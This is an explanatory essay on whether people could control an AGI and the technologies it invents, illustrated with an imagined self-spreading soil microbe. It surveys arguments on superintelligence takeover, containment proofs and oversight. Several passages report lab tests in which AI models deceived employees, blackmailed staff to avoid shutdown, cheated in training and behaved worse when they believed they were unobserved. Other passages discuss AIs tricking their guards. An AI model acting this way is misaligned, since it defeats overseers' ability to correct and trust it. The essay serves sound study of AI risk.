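# Whether humans could control the technologies an artificial general intelligence invents, and why its builders might destroy themselves

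## What controlling an AI's inventions would involve

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all human intellectual work, including research, at expert level or above. AI is a much wider term. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, applies it to any artificial computational system whose complex behaviour helps it reach goals, which includes game-playing programs and driverless cars as well as the general systems that some companies hope to build. Unlike a game-playing program, an AGI could do research and so invent new drugs, materials, organisms, weapons and other AI systems, possibly faster than the people in charge of it could follow.

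This raises the questions of whether people could keep control of such a system and its inventions, and why anyone would build it if there was a serious chance that they could not. Müller writes that, beyond the usual worries about a new technology, AI raises the fear that it may end "the era of human control on planet Earth".

A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses the best humans, alone or in groups, at nearly all intellectual tasks. An agent is an AI that pursues goals by taking actions over many steps, rather than only answering questions. An AGI might or might not be an agent. Alignment means making an AI's aims and behaviour match what its makers, or people at large, intend. The control problem is how people could keep a system more capable than themselves acting as they wish.

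### The inventor and the invention

The makers of an AGI would have to control both the AI system and the technologies it invents. In their preprint *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that writers on the subject usually use "loss of control" to mean a failure to constrain the AI itself, and seldom to mean the loss of things people ultimately care about, such as a reliable supply of food.

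An imaginary case helps to keep the two apart. Suppose that a company asks an AGI for a way to grow wheat and maize without fertiliser, and the AGI designs a soil microbe. The microbe takes nitrogen from the air, turns it into a form that the crops can absorb, and spreads by itself from field to field, so that a farmer need never buy it twice. (Bacteria on the roots of beans and clover already do the nitrogen part.)

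Even if the AGI is perfectly aligned, follows the request as its makers meant it and conceals nothing from them, the microbe may do great damage, because neither the company nor the AGI knew how it would behave in soils outside the trials. It might load rivers with nitrogen, for example, or crowd out fungi that forests depend on. If the AGI is badly misaligned and would copy itself out of the company's computers at the first opportunity, the microbe could still be harmless and feed a continent.

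Testing that the AGI is safe does not show that the microbe is safe, and a run of good harvests is poor evidence that the AGI is safe. The two problems are connected, though, if the company's scientists cannot work out for themselves why the microbe behaves as it does. They will then rely on the AGI's explanation, and whether they can trust it depends on whether the AGI is aligned.

### What it means to be in control

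Chin and colleagues complain, with some justice, that people who write about losing control rarely define control. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. This definition excludes control over a plan to travel faster than light, because physics forbids it, and over a plan to win an honest lottery, because winning depends on chance and so cannot be reliable. It also excludes control over the sunrise, which would happen anyway.

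They also express the idea as a function, f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s for reaching it. It returns yes if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of attaining it, and no otherwise. One can then fix the goal and look for any available system that returns yes. This shows that a person or a state may control one goal but not another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other. For example, a government could control the goal "enough wheat every year" but have no way to keep the microbe out of its nature reserves.

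On this account, the four requirements for control include that a person or body can keep setting goals and can drop or replace those that fail. A state whose fertiliser factories had closed after the microbe spread would have lost some control in this sense, even if every harvest were good, because it could no longer return to the old way of farming.

Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heater on or off, and reads the temperature again. For the microbe, sensing would mean sampling soil and water, deciding would fall to an authority with the power to act on the samples, and intervening would require a treatment that killed the microbe or stopped its spread. Chin and colleagues add a theorem by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby that a good regulator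 needs a good model of whatever it regulates. Even perfect samples would be of little use to an authority that could not predict from them what the microbe would do.

The loop must also have enough possible responses to meet whatever may go wrong, which Ashby in 1956 called requisite variety. A heater that copes with a mild winter but fails in a blizzard lacks it. So does a powerful heater whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year, because responses must be timely as well as strong. If the area the microbe occupied doubled every month, an inspector who sampled once a year would find it covering 4,096 times the area it had at the last visit. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do in practice (its effective variety), and only effective variety counts towards control. A ministry might have a treatment that kills the microbe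 but never use it, because the treatment also ruins a season's crop and no minister would order it.

Finally, the goals of the parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company whose drivers have their own aims. These need to match the company's aims only where the two interact, on the road and during working hours. In the microbe's case, the parts would include the company that sells it, the farmers, the inspectors and the AGI. The AGI may count as something that sets goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed.

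These requirements can conflict, and for an AI inventor the conflict is severe. A more capable subordinate can handle more trouble, but it also has more ways to depart from its instructions. Rules that keep it to those instructions usually limit what it can do. If a company confined its AGI to the kinds of designs that human biologists already understand, the company would face fewer surprises but give up much of what made an AGI worth building.

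Chin and colleagues stress that nobody has complete control in this sense. No control loop is perfect, and no stock of responses covers every disturbance. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without directing each sheep. Control is therefore a matter of degree, and any claim about it must specify who has it and at what level. Nobody can say whether humans could control an AGI's inventions without first specifying which humans, what goal, and how much reliability they require.

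Chin and colleagues discuss two social theorists, Watson and Brezovec, who deny that anyone controls a political system or a public debate from outside; one can only disturb it and see what happens. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping a system's conditions so that it tends towards the outcome one wants is close to what they mean by control, and that the dispute is partly about framing. That seems right, though it implies that much control over societies is loose. Their definition also leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to whoever sets the goals, so a humanity that lowered its ambitions far enough might count as being in control. Chin and colleagues partly guard against this by counting it as a loss of control when someone gives up at the first failure or swaps a productive goal for an unproductive one, but telling surrender from sensible adjustment will often be a matter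 of judgement.

Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, which matters more than these difficulties. The microbe has no aims and would not take control of anything, but if it spread beyond anyone's power to manage it, farmers and governments would still have lost control.

### Four questions about the microbe

Controlling an invention like the microbe depends on whether people can understand it, test it, decide whether to release it, and recall it.

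Biologists understand the design if they can follow it well enough to predict what the microbe will do in conditions the AGI did not mention. A fluent explanation is not enough if they can only accept or reject it as a whole.

Testing can make up for some lack of understanding. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But a greenhouse trial covers a handful of soils over a few seasons, so it would miss an effect that takes twenty years to build up in a forest. An AGI might shorten the design work from years to days, but the forest would not respond any faster.

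Somebody must have the authority to decide whether a product is released. For most products, a national regulator is enough. But a microbe that spreads by itself crosses borders, so a country that permits its release also decides for its neighbours, and a single company or farmer who releases it without permission decides for everyone.

The microbe differs from ordinary products most in how hard it is to recall. When a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes, the number of cars stays fixed, but the microbe would keep multiplying during a recall. If recall is impossible, the other three answers have to be good before the first release, because people can't rely on withdrawing the microbe if it fails. A version that died out after one season would require much less understanding and testing, but users would have to buy it again each spring. Much of the disagreement about AGI is over how many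 of its inventions would last like the original microbe rather than die out.

### From checkers to superintelligence

The fear that machines would escape their makers is older than the electronic computer. In the nineteenth century, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines might come to rule people. In 1951, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas on the subject).

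The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave reasons for what Turing had remarked on only briefly. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and so must always remain subject to its maker. Wiener wrote that this belief had led many people to dismiss Butler's prediction. His counterexample was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had programmed it, using tactics he had not foreseen. Wiener allowed that people might in principle eventually understand how any machine works, but he worried that they might understand it only after the machine had finished its task, when it would be too late to criticize what it was doing. He concluded that human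 understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance.

This argument requires only that the machine be faster than people, not cleverer. An off switch does not answer it, as Wiener showed by comparison with locomotor ataxia. Patients with this condition may have sound muscles and motor nerves yet be unable to stand, because they cannot feel how their limbs are placed. Similarly, people with an off switch cannot use it properly if they do not know when to press it. In the terms that Chin and colleagues use, they can still intervene, but their sensing has failed.

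Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He thought careful instructions would not fully solve the problem, because people want a servant who is both intelligent and obedient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". At the end of the article, he turned to science and rejected the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

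The British mathematician I. J. Good viewed the same prospect far more eagerly. His *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) predicted that a sufficiently good machine would design a better one, after which people would hand over to machines "all the problems of science and technology". He thought the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined such a machine much as writers now define a superintelligence. It also coined the term "intelligence explosion" for the process in which machines design ever better machines, also known as recursive self-improvement.

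In the most famous sentence of that paper, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to an article on Gizmodo, writers who quote him almost always leave out this condition, along with the paper's opening sentence, in which Good declares that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good thus thought the machine necessary for survival and expected it to provide the method of controlling it. This is a strange position, because people would have to know that the machine was docile before they could rely on its advice about how to keep it so. Good's condition would be a sensible plan if they could check the advice independently, but otherwise it assumes the docility that is in doubt. He also admitted that he could not predict the machines' inventions.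 Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, he wrote, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

In *Engines of creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (1986) expected advances in AI and in molecular engineering, the construction of objects atom by atom, to produce tiny mechanisms controlled by microscopic computers. In the book, AI would speed up engineering by designing new technologies, so the danger lies in what it designs as much as in the AI itself. Foresight International's review of the book, also titled *Engines of Creation*, summarizes its argument that the benefits of technology and the pressure of competition drive people forward, and that a fatal error becomes more likely as they go faster. Wiener had warned against rushing, but Drexler assumed that nobody could slow the rush and proposed that people work on their foresight.

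The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his best-known comparison, as described on a University of York web page, the fate of humans would come to depend on a machine superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Bostrom considered skill at technological research one source of such a system's power. An AI that could design new weapons or means of surveillance would not need to start with an army. On this view, an AI might use its inventions to escape control, so controlling the AI and controlling its inventions are connected problems.

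Bostrom sorted the proposed methods of control into two families. The first limits what the AI can do. In remarks in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he gave the examples of denying it internet access and robotic arms. He said such limits might help in the early stages but could not contain a superintelligence for long, since it might trick its guards. The second family shapes what the AI is motivated to do, so that it would not misuse its abilities even if it were free to. Bostrom put more weight on motivation, with limits on capability as a supplement.

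Both families of methods control the AI, and neither is enough to control the microbe. An AGI without internet access or robotic arms can still print out a design. Once the company's own staff have built the organism and put it in a field, confining the AGI does not contain the organism. Good motivation helps more, because a well-meaning AGI would report the risks it knew of, but it could not report risks it did not know of. And if alignment means doing what the owners intend, an aligned AGI might well supply a dangerous microbe to owners who intended harm.

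### Three routes to self-destruction

The makers of an AGI could destroy themselves and other people in three ways. The system could turn against them. One of its inventions could have an effect nobody foresaw. Or people could use an invention against each other.

Chin and colleagues report that AI risks are commonly sorted into misalignment, misuse and structural risks. These are, roughly, a system with the wrong aims, people with bad aims, and harm that arises from the wider arrangement of society. Misalignment covers the system that turns on its makers, and misuse covers the weapon in human hands. The unforeseen effect of an invention does not fit exactly into any of the three categories, because they sort risks by what is wrong with the AI, its users or their circumstances, and an invention can cause harm even when nothing is wrong with the AI and no one means harm.

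The microbe could be involved in any of the three. A misaligned AGI might give it a property that the AGI's makers had not asked for and would not notice. An aligned AGI might design it in good faith but be mistaken about its effect on forests. Or the microbe might work as expected, and a state with the only treatment against it might use that treatment to threaten its neighbours' harvests.

An AGI that turns against its makers, inventions with unforeseen effects, and deliberate use of dangerous inventions each call for a different defence. The arguments that nobody could ever control a superintelligence bear mainly on the first danger, which perfect alignment would remove. Alignment would lower the risk of unforeseen effects only as far as the AGI's own knowledge allowed. It might give no protection against deliberate use, and Bostrom later argued, in his vulnerable world hypothesis, that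 some discoveries could devastate civilisation even if very few people wished to misuse them. The dangers also make one another worse. A government that expects its rival to field an AI-designed technology within months has a reason to skip trials of its own technology and to give its AGI more freedom than its engineers advise.

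## The case that control would be lost

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the physicist Anthony Aguirre reach similar conclusions with different arguments. All four expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, which they think people could not control.

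People who argue that humans could not keep control mean different things by "could not". Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of the word "impossible". One refers to a mathematical proof from stated axioms. The other means "I can't see any way to do that", and Yudkowsky said he had only ever used the word in this weaker sense. He had even criticised people who declared safe AI impossible, because their claim covers every design that anyone will ever think of, and a single counterexample would refute it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) accordingly limits its forecast of human extinction to a superintelligence built with roughly the field's current understanding and methods. That forecast could therefore be right today and out of date after a breakthrough in alignment research. Yampolskiy seeks the stronger result, that no such breakthrough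 is possible.

### From training to catastrophe

The practical argument starts from how companies make AI systems. A large AI model is a set of many billions of numbers. To train it, engineers run a program that gives the model an example, scores its output, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. The engineers choose the examples and the scoring rule, but they do not write the model's aims, and so far they can read only part of what the numbers represent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects much of the case that loss of control is inevitable, but he agrees on this point. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that training is more like growing something than building it.

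Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter on this problem, "You Don't Get What You Train For", covers how training differs from natural selection and what that implies about the things an AI will want, according to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 4*. Sugar helped our ancestors survive and have children, so natural selection favoured those who liked sweet food. This worked only because nearly everything sweet was also nourishing, and their descendants later invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI that scored well for helpfulness might likewise have acquired some other aim that coincided with helpfulness in every situation its makers had tried. The difference would show when the AI had options that its training had not contained, and an AI that invents technologies would create such options.

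The comparison shows that a training process can produce the wrong aims, but not how often it will. Unlike AI training, natural selection had no engineers to notice the craving for sweeteners, add examples that penalised it, and start again.

*Why ASI Alignment Is Hard*, an essay on the forum LessWrong (ASI is artificial superintelligence), adds that makers cannot specify exactly what they want or know exactly what they have built. Philosophers have disagreed for millennia about what would be good for humanity, and a plausible instruction can be terrible if taken literally. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) repeats Bostrom's example of a machine told to maximise happiness, which destroys all life on Earth because it can run simulations of happy thoughts more efficiently.

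The next premise is that power is useful for almost any aim, so a wrong aim could do more than produce harmless oddities. Amodei summarises the usual reasoning fairly before he attacks it. Developers train a model on thousands of tasks, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs. Gaining as much power as possible over its surroundings helps with nearly all of them. The model may learn that general lesson and apply it outside training, at people's expense. In Bostrom's standard illustration, a machine aims to make as many paperclips as it can. It can make more if it gains metal, energy and factories, and if it is not switched off. Limiting the number may not make the machine safe. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, recounts Bostrom's point that a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be quite certain of its count, so it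 may keep using up resources to check.

MIRI calls it a fallacy to conclude that a good outcome is as likely as a bad one just because nobody knows what a superintelligence would aim at. *The problem* (2025), a later posting of MIRI's text, says that most possible goals would be very bad for people, and that most of the states of the world a superintelligence might try to bring about could not support human life. This is true of goals picked at random. It is much less clear for the goals that training produces, which are the subject of Amodei's objection, because developers train their models largely on human writing.

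The argument also requires that the system be able to outwit the people guarding it. MIRI sees no reason for AI to level off at human ability. In the board game Go, AI went from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best within a year. The program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and a company can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

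Go is a favourable case, however, because its rules fit inside a computer. A program can play millions of games in the time it takes to grow one crop. Amodei expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but he notes that it may have to wait for the physical world to respond. Those waits would slow an AGI's work on soil microbes, but might hardly slow its work on computer security or on persuading the people who guard it. Wiener's checkers program had already found tactics that its programmer did not foresee. Guards can only block the means of escape they think of, and an AGI that did research would constantly look for new ways of doing things as part of its job.

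When a bridge falls down, engineers normally learn from the failure and build the next one differently. But a superintelligence that seized power would have strong reason to prevent people from building a corrected version, so the first serious failure might be the last. Yampolskiy reports the view that people will get only one chance at the hardest version of the control problem, though they may have several at easier versions. Practice on weaker systems helps only if the same methods also work on a system strong enough to escape. MIRI thinks they probably would not, and asks governments for an aggressive policy response before anyone tries.

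How much practice people would get is disputed. One commenter on *The Problem* on LessWrong objected that MIRI's outlook relies on a very fast rise from AGI to superintelligence, and that if researchers had three years to work on near-human AIs first, it would be much harder to say whether an AI takeover was likely. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor agrees with MIRI that AI will not stop at the human level and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, but disagrees mainly about how hard it is to align an AI adequately. The sweetener comparison doesn't settle that question, because it shows at most that training will miss its target by some distance, and people might survive a near miss.

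MIRI also appeals to expert opinion, citing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever signed it, among others. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% could sign that statement, whereas MIRI expects extinction. In remarks that MIRI quotes, Hinton once suggested a 10% chance within 20 years and another time put the risk above 50%. His estimates vary so much that they look more like expressions of alarm than measurements.

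### Amodei's objection

Amodei accepts part of this argument. He thinks a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. But he disputes that it would inevitably choose to.

He complains that the pessimists mistake a vague conceptual argument full of hidden assumptions for a definitive proof. People who don't build AI systems every day, he writes, badly misjudge how easily a neat story about AI can turn out wrong. The pessimistic story depends on predicting what a model will generalise from millions of training environments, and researchers' predictions of that kind have repeatedly failed.

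He singles out the hidden assumption that a model must have one coherent, narrow goal and pursue it by whatever means work best. He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically messier than that. In the first stage of training, models take in a huge amount of human writing and with it a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, which he calls personas. He believes later training mostly selects among these personas rather than giving the model a new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, instead of leaving it to conclude on its own that seizing power would help. If he is right, the risk depends on what share of the characters in human writing are dangerous, and counting all possible goals tells us little about it.

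This is a good reply to the claim of inevitability, but it has two weaknesses. First, Amodei himself says that models become more coherent over long periods as they become more capable, because longer tasks require it. The messiness he finds in present models may therefore fade just as they become dangerous. Second, a humanlike character can be unsafe. He accepts that a model could pick up a power-hungry persona from fiction and seek power because that is its character, without reasoning that power would help it reach some other goal.

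So he settles on what he calls a more moderate and more robust version of the pessimistic view. Models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, and some will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. A model might have read too many stories about machines that rebel. It might push a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for the way it treats animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game where the goal is to defeat everyone else. His argument doesn't depend on showing that any particular one of these will happen, because he thinks the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability is enough to create an existential danger.

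His evidence comes from laboratory tests. When Anthropic gave its model Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil, Claude deceived and undermined the company's employees. When researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and models from other major companies often did the same. In a third experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After it cheated, it behaved destructively in other ways, apparently because it had come to treat itself as a "bad person". Anthropic solved that problem by changing the instructions to permit the cheating.

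Critics say that such tests entrap the model by making bad behaviour the logical choice. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which people will recognise only in hindsight, and that the cheating experiment used real production training environments. I think that experiment is the most informative of the three he describes, and it supports both sides.

Engineers found a simple fix for a fault that looked alarming, and Amodei hopes to make progress in the same way. But they found the fix after the failure, and learning from failures works only as long as people can survive them.

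Amodei also rejects the hope that many AIs would keep one another in check, as people do. Companies share training methods, he argues, so their systems may fail in the same way at the same time. Yampolskiy likewise thinks that several AIs are harder to make safe than one. Nor does Amodei trust companies to catch misalignment before release, since a good test result is weak evidence if the model behaves well because it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests, and when researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, its behaviour became worse.

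Amodei would respond with better training of a model's character, research into its internal workings, monitoring with public disclosure of problems, and legislation. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. He has direct experience of these systems that most of his opponents lack, but he also runs a company that sells them. Both he and MIRI rely on judgement to estimate the odds. His objection defeats the claim that disaster is certain, but the remaining danger is still one that most industries would consider intolerable.

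### An AI's own control problem

The economist Joshua Gans accepts the paperclip story's assumptions and asks what a really intelligent paperclip machine would do. To become more powerful, it might have to create another AI and then control it. If people cannot control a machine stronger than themselves, perhaps the paperclip machine cannot control one stronger than itself.

Gans uses a model that economists call a jungle economy, in which each person has a strength between 0 and 1 and can seize everything that a weaker person holds. Seizing things uses up no resources, and the weak cannot band together. In this model, an AI that is stronger than everybody and always has a use for more resources ends up with everything.

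The AI starts with no strength, though, and must spend resources to gain it. It chooses a strength y that maximizes F(y) − c(y), where F(y) is the total resources held by people weaker than y and c(y) is the resources needed to become that strong. If the next stronger person always holds more than the AI must spend to overtake them, the AI keeps gaining strength until it has overtaken everyone. It can fund each step with what it took in the previous one, provided that the first step requires no resources.

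In this model, a control problem exists when someone switches on an AI that is stronger than its maker, has different interests, and wants more than its maker and everyone weaker have combined. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it.

Suppose the paperclip machine has bought enough wire to make a thousand paperclips. If it switches on a power-seeking AI, that AI will take the wire and use it to gain more power, and no paperclips will be made. The machine therefore leaves the power-seeking AI switched off. It will still use research AIs, because they hold no power and it can withhold resources from them. Gans concludes that such machines would get their resources only through voluntary trade, so their existence could not make people worse off.

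Gans acknowledges that his argument depends on assumptions. If an AI could write its successor's goals reliably enough, it would have less reason to hold back from building one, although Gans doubts that this would be easy. If it could instead improve itself directly and keep its original goals, the control problem would return in full. He presents his paper more as a set of conditions that would give some assurance if they held than as a call for complacency.

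Those conditions look fragile. Amodei expects companies to run millions of copies of the same model. The copies might well share an aim, and then the conflict of interest that restrains Gans's machine would not arise. Research and power may also be hard to separate for an AGI, because a new weapon or a new way of breaking into computers is a research result that gives power to whoever has it. Voluntary trade doesn't protect everyone either. The company could sell its nitrogen-fixing microbe only to willing farmers, and the microbe could still ruin the rivers of people who had bought nothing.

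The model also gives only AIs that foresee the problem a reason to hold back. Gans's result doesn't rule out a person switching on a power-seeking AI despite the danger he describes. Still, he has found a gap in the usual account, which tends to assume that an AI could control its successors even though no human has worked out how to control the AI.

### The halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues claim much more than MIRI does. They argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because no procedure could determine whether it would do harm. Their proof builds on a result of Turing's. Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and Turing showed that no general procedure can take any program and any input and always determine correctly which will happen. Computer scientists call this the halting problem. The new proof shows that a perfect detector of harm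 would solve it:

1. Assume that there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that works for every program R and every input D. It always finishes, and it correctly answers yes or no to the question whether running R on D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people. T runs in isolation, so it can do no harm itself.
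3. If T finishes, HaltHarm harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches its harmful step.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer is yes if T finishes and no if it does not.
5. Harm has now solved the halting problem for T and I, which could have been any program and input. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

A perfect guard would let every harmless program run and block every harmful one. It would need Harm to tell them apart, so it cannot exist either. To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine could run any program and that at least one act it could perform is harmful. They add that people might not know when superintelligence had arrived, because Rice's theorem, a more general result about programs, implies that no procedure can always recognise it.

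The derivation is valid, but it applies only to a procedure that must be right about every possible program. It does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. A program that adds two numbers and stops is easy to verify, and Yampolskiy grants that people can fully verify one that plays noughts and crosses.

Alfonseca and colleagues' own example illustrates the gap between solving a problem in general and solving particular cases. A busy beaver is a program of a given size that, starting from a blank tape, writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the best known program with five states (a measure of its size) wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others of that size were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked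 proof, though the general problem remains unsolvable.

A guard can also be safe without being perfect. Suppose a checker lets a program run only if it can prove the program harmless. Given HaltHarm and some baffling program T, it would refuse, but its refusal would not show whether T finishes, so the contradiction in step 5 would not arise. The checker would reject many harmless programs, and a very crude checker would reject all of them, but it would never let a harmful one through. A time limit also helps. Nobody can determine in general whether a program will ever finish, but anyone can find out whether it finishes within a million steps by running it in isolation for that long.

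Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They note that engineers already use mathematical proof to check some software, for example in train scheduling, but that this method works only for highly restricted kinds of program. A superintelligence worth having would take the state of the whole world as its input, since people would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They think that restricting it enough to verify it would make it useless for such problems.

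That may be right, but it is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the theorem. The greater difficulty is defining "harms people" mathematically. A proof that the microbe was safe would have to start from a model of soils, rivers and forests, and would be only as reliable as that model. These difficulties would remain even if the halting problem were solvable. The theorem also applies to ordinary software, and Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people already run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety. If a superintelligence is more worrying than a phone app, the reason must be its abilities and aims, which are the subject of the practical argument.

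Yampolskiy's wider thesis has a similar strength and weakness. He points out that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable. He says computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before they put resources into it. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks a solution to it would also solve the easier ones. He concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for 100% safe AI, and that there is no such thing as partial safety when human existence is at stake.

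Nothing is safe by that standard. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction and a one-in-two chance both fall short of complete safety, but no sensible government would treat them alike. If control is a matter of degree, as Chin and colleagues maintain, a proof that complete control is impossible does not settle how much control people could have. Yampolskiy's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. A company that proposes to build something more capable than everyone who might restrain it should have a better argument than that nobody has proved control impossible.

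### Power without rebellion

Aguirre's argument is unusual because part of it would hold even if alignment succeeded completely. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) writes that present systems may be highly capable but narrow, general but dependent on constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. A full AGI would be highly capable, general and autonomous at once, and he thinks this combination is what would let it replace people. He has no such objection to what he calls tool AI.

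Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, defines meaningful human control by five properties. People must be able to:

- comprehend the system
- modify its goals
- set boundaries on its behaviour
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency

The list is more concrete than Chin and colleagues' definition, and it concerns control of the AI itself. A company could have all five and still be unable to recall a microbe the AI had designed.

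He gives three arguments that nobody could control a superintelligence in this way. One is that control is adversarial by nature. It sets people against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and he expects them to lose no matter what constraints they start with. This argument depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's premises, because there is no contest unless the system's aims lead it to resist. Amodei's objection applies here too.

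Another argument is that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that their control over it would be either impossible or meaningless. Aguirre illustrates this with a chief executive who experiences one working week for every fifty that pass at her company. In the retelling by Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, several working weeks go by whenever she sleeps (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 435*). Her staff mean well, but they can't wait for her, so they find ways to make decisions without her until the company more or less runs itself. Clark calls the analogy "quite persuasive" and says that such arguments are becoming harder to rebut, since problems that Aguirre and others warned about for years now appear in ordinary AI systems.

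In the microbe's case, suppose that a perfectly aligned AGI, which neither rebels nor deceives anyone, produces fifty designs in the time the company's biologists need to review one. They could approve the other forty-nine unread, but then the AGI would in effect be making the decisions. Or they could make those designs wait, but then the company would give up most of what it built the AGI for.

One reply is that a *perfectly* aligned AGI would care about its owners' wish to stay in charge. It could slow down, or bring them only the most important decisions. Shareholders meet once a year and understand little of their company's daily work, but they can still replace its directors. People who can still change the system's goals have kept an important part of control, by Chin and colleagues' definition.

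The reply is sound but incomplete, because the owners would also have to know when to use that power. Shareholders have auditors and journalists who think at the same speed as the managers they watch. The owners of a superintelligence might have no such help, which is the same difficulty Wiener raised about the off switch.

Another reply is to build a corrigible superintelligence, meaning one that accepts correction and shutdown. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls this paradoxical, because such a system would be accepting constraints it could overcome. If it accepts them because it truly values doing so, its makers have already solved the alignment problem without corrigibility's help. The paper grants that a capable system might decide to accept correction to keep people's trust. Even then, people might hand over more and more decisions as they saw how much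 better the system was at making them. The paper compares this with emergency powers, which since the Roman dictators have tended to expand and become normal when the conditions that limited them weakened.

Finally, Aguirre argues that the circumstances in which companies develop AI would undermine any controls. Companies and states are racing, delegation saves money, and AI systems might spread by themselves. The biologists who make forty-nine designs wait would be competing with a company that doesn't make its designs wait. He concludes that AI would increasingly absorb power from its makers rather than give them power as a tool does, and that the outcome of the race would only determine "who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world".

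This is the most convincing of his three arguments, because it requires no theory of what a superintelligence would want. It is also the most open to human choice, since competitors can agree on rules and a regulator can make all of them wait. Aguirre accepts that developers might, in theory, keep control of a superintelligence if they built it from formally verified systems, with extreme care, and expanded its abilities gradually, although this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. In practice, that would mean using something like the checker that rejects whatever it cannot prove safe, and people would have to accept its pace. The AGI could speed things up by helping the biologists review its fifty designs, but they would then be relying on the AGI's account of its own inventions.

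## The case for using trusted AI to check the inventions

A company whose biologists can review only one design in fifty could ask a second AI system to review the others. Amodei hopes for this kind of help with scientific advances that arrive faster than people can foresee their effects, such as radical changes to human biology. He writes that people could use AI itself "to anticipate and prevent these problems", provided they can trust it not to kill them, it is not the tool of an oppressive government, and it is genuinely working for them. He adds that none of this is guaranteed.

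Scalable oversight covers methods that let weaker supervisors, often helped by AI, judge the work of stronger systems. If such methods work, people who cannot match the inventing AI need only one helper that they have good reason to trust. That helper can help them check a slightly stronger system, which can then help them check an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) lists 2025 proposals from Google DeepMind and Anthropic's alignment team among the methods that share this goal.

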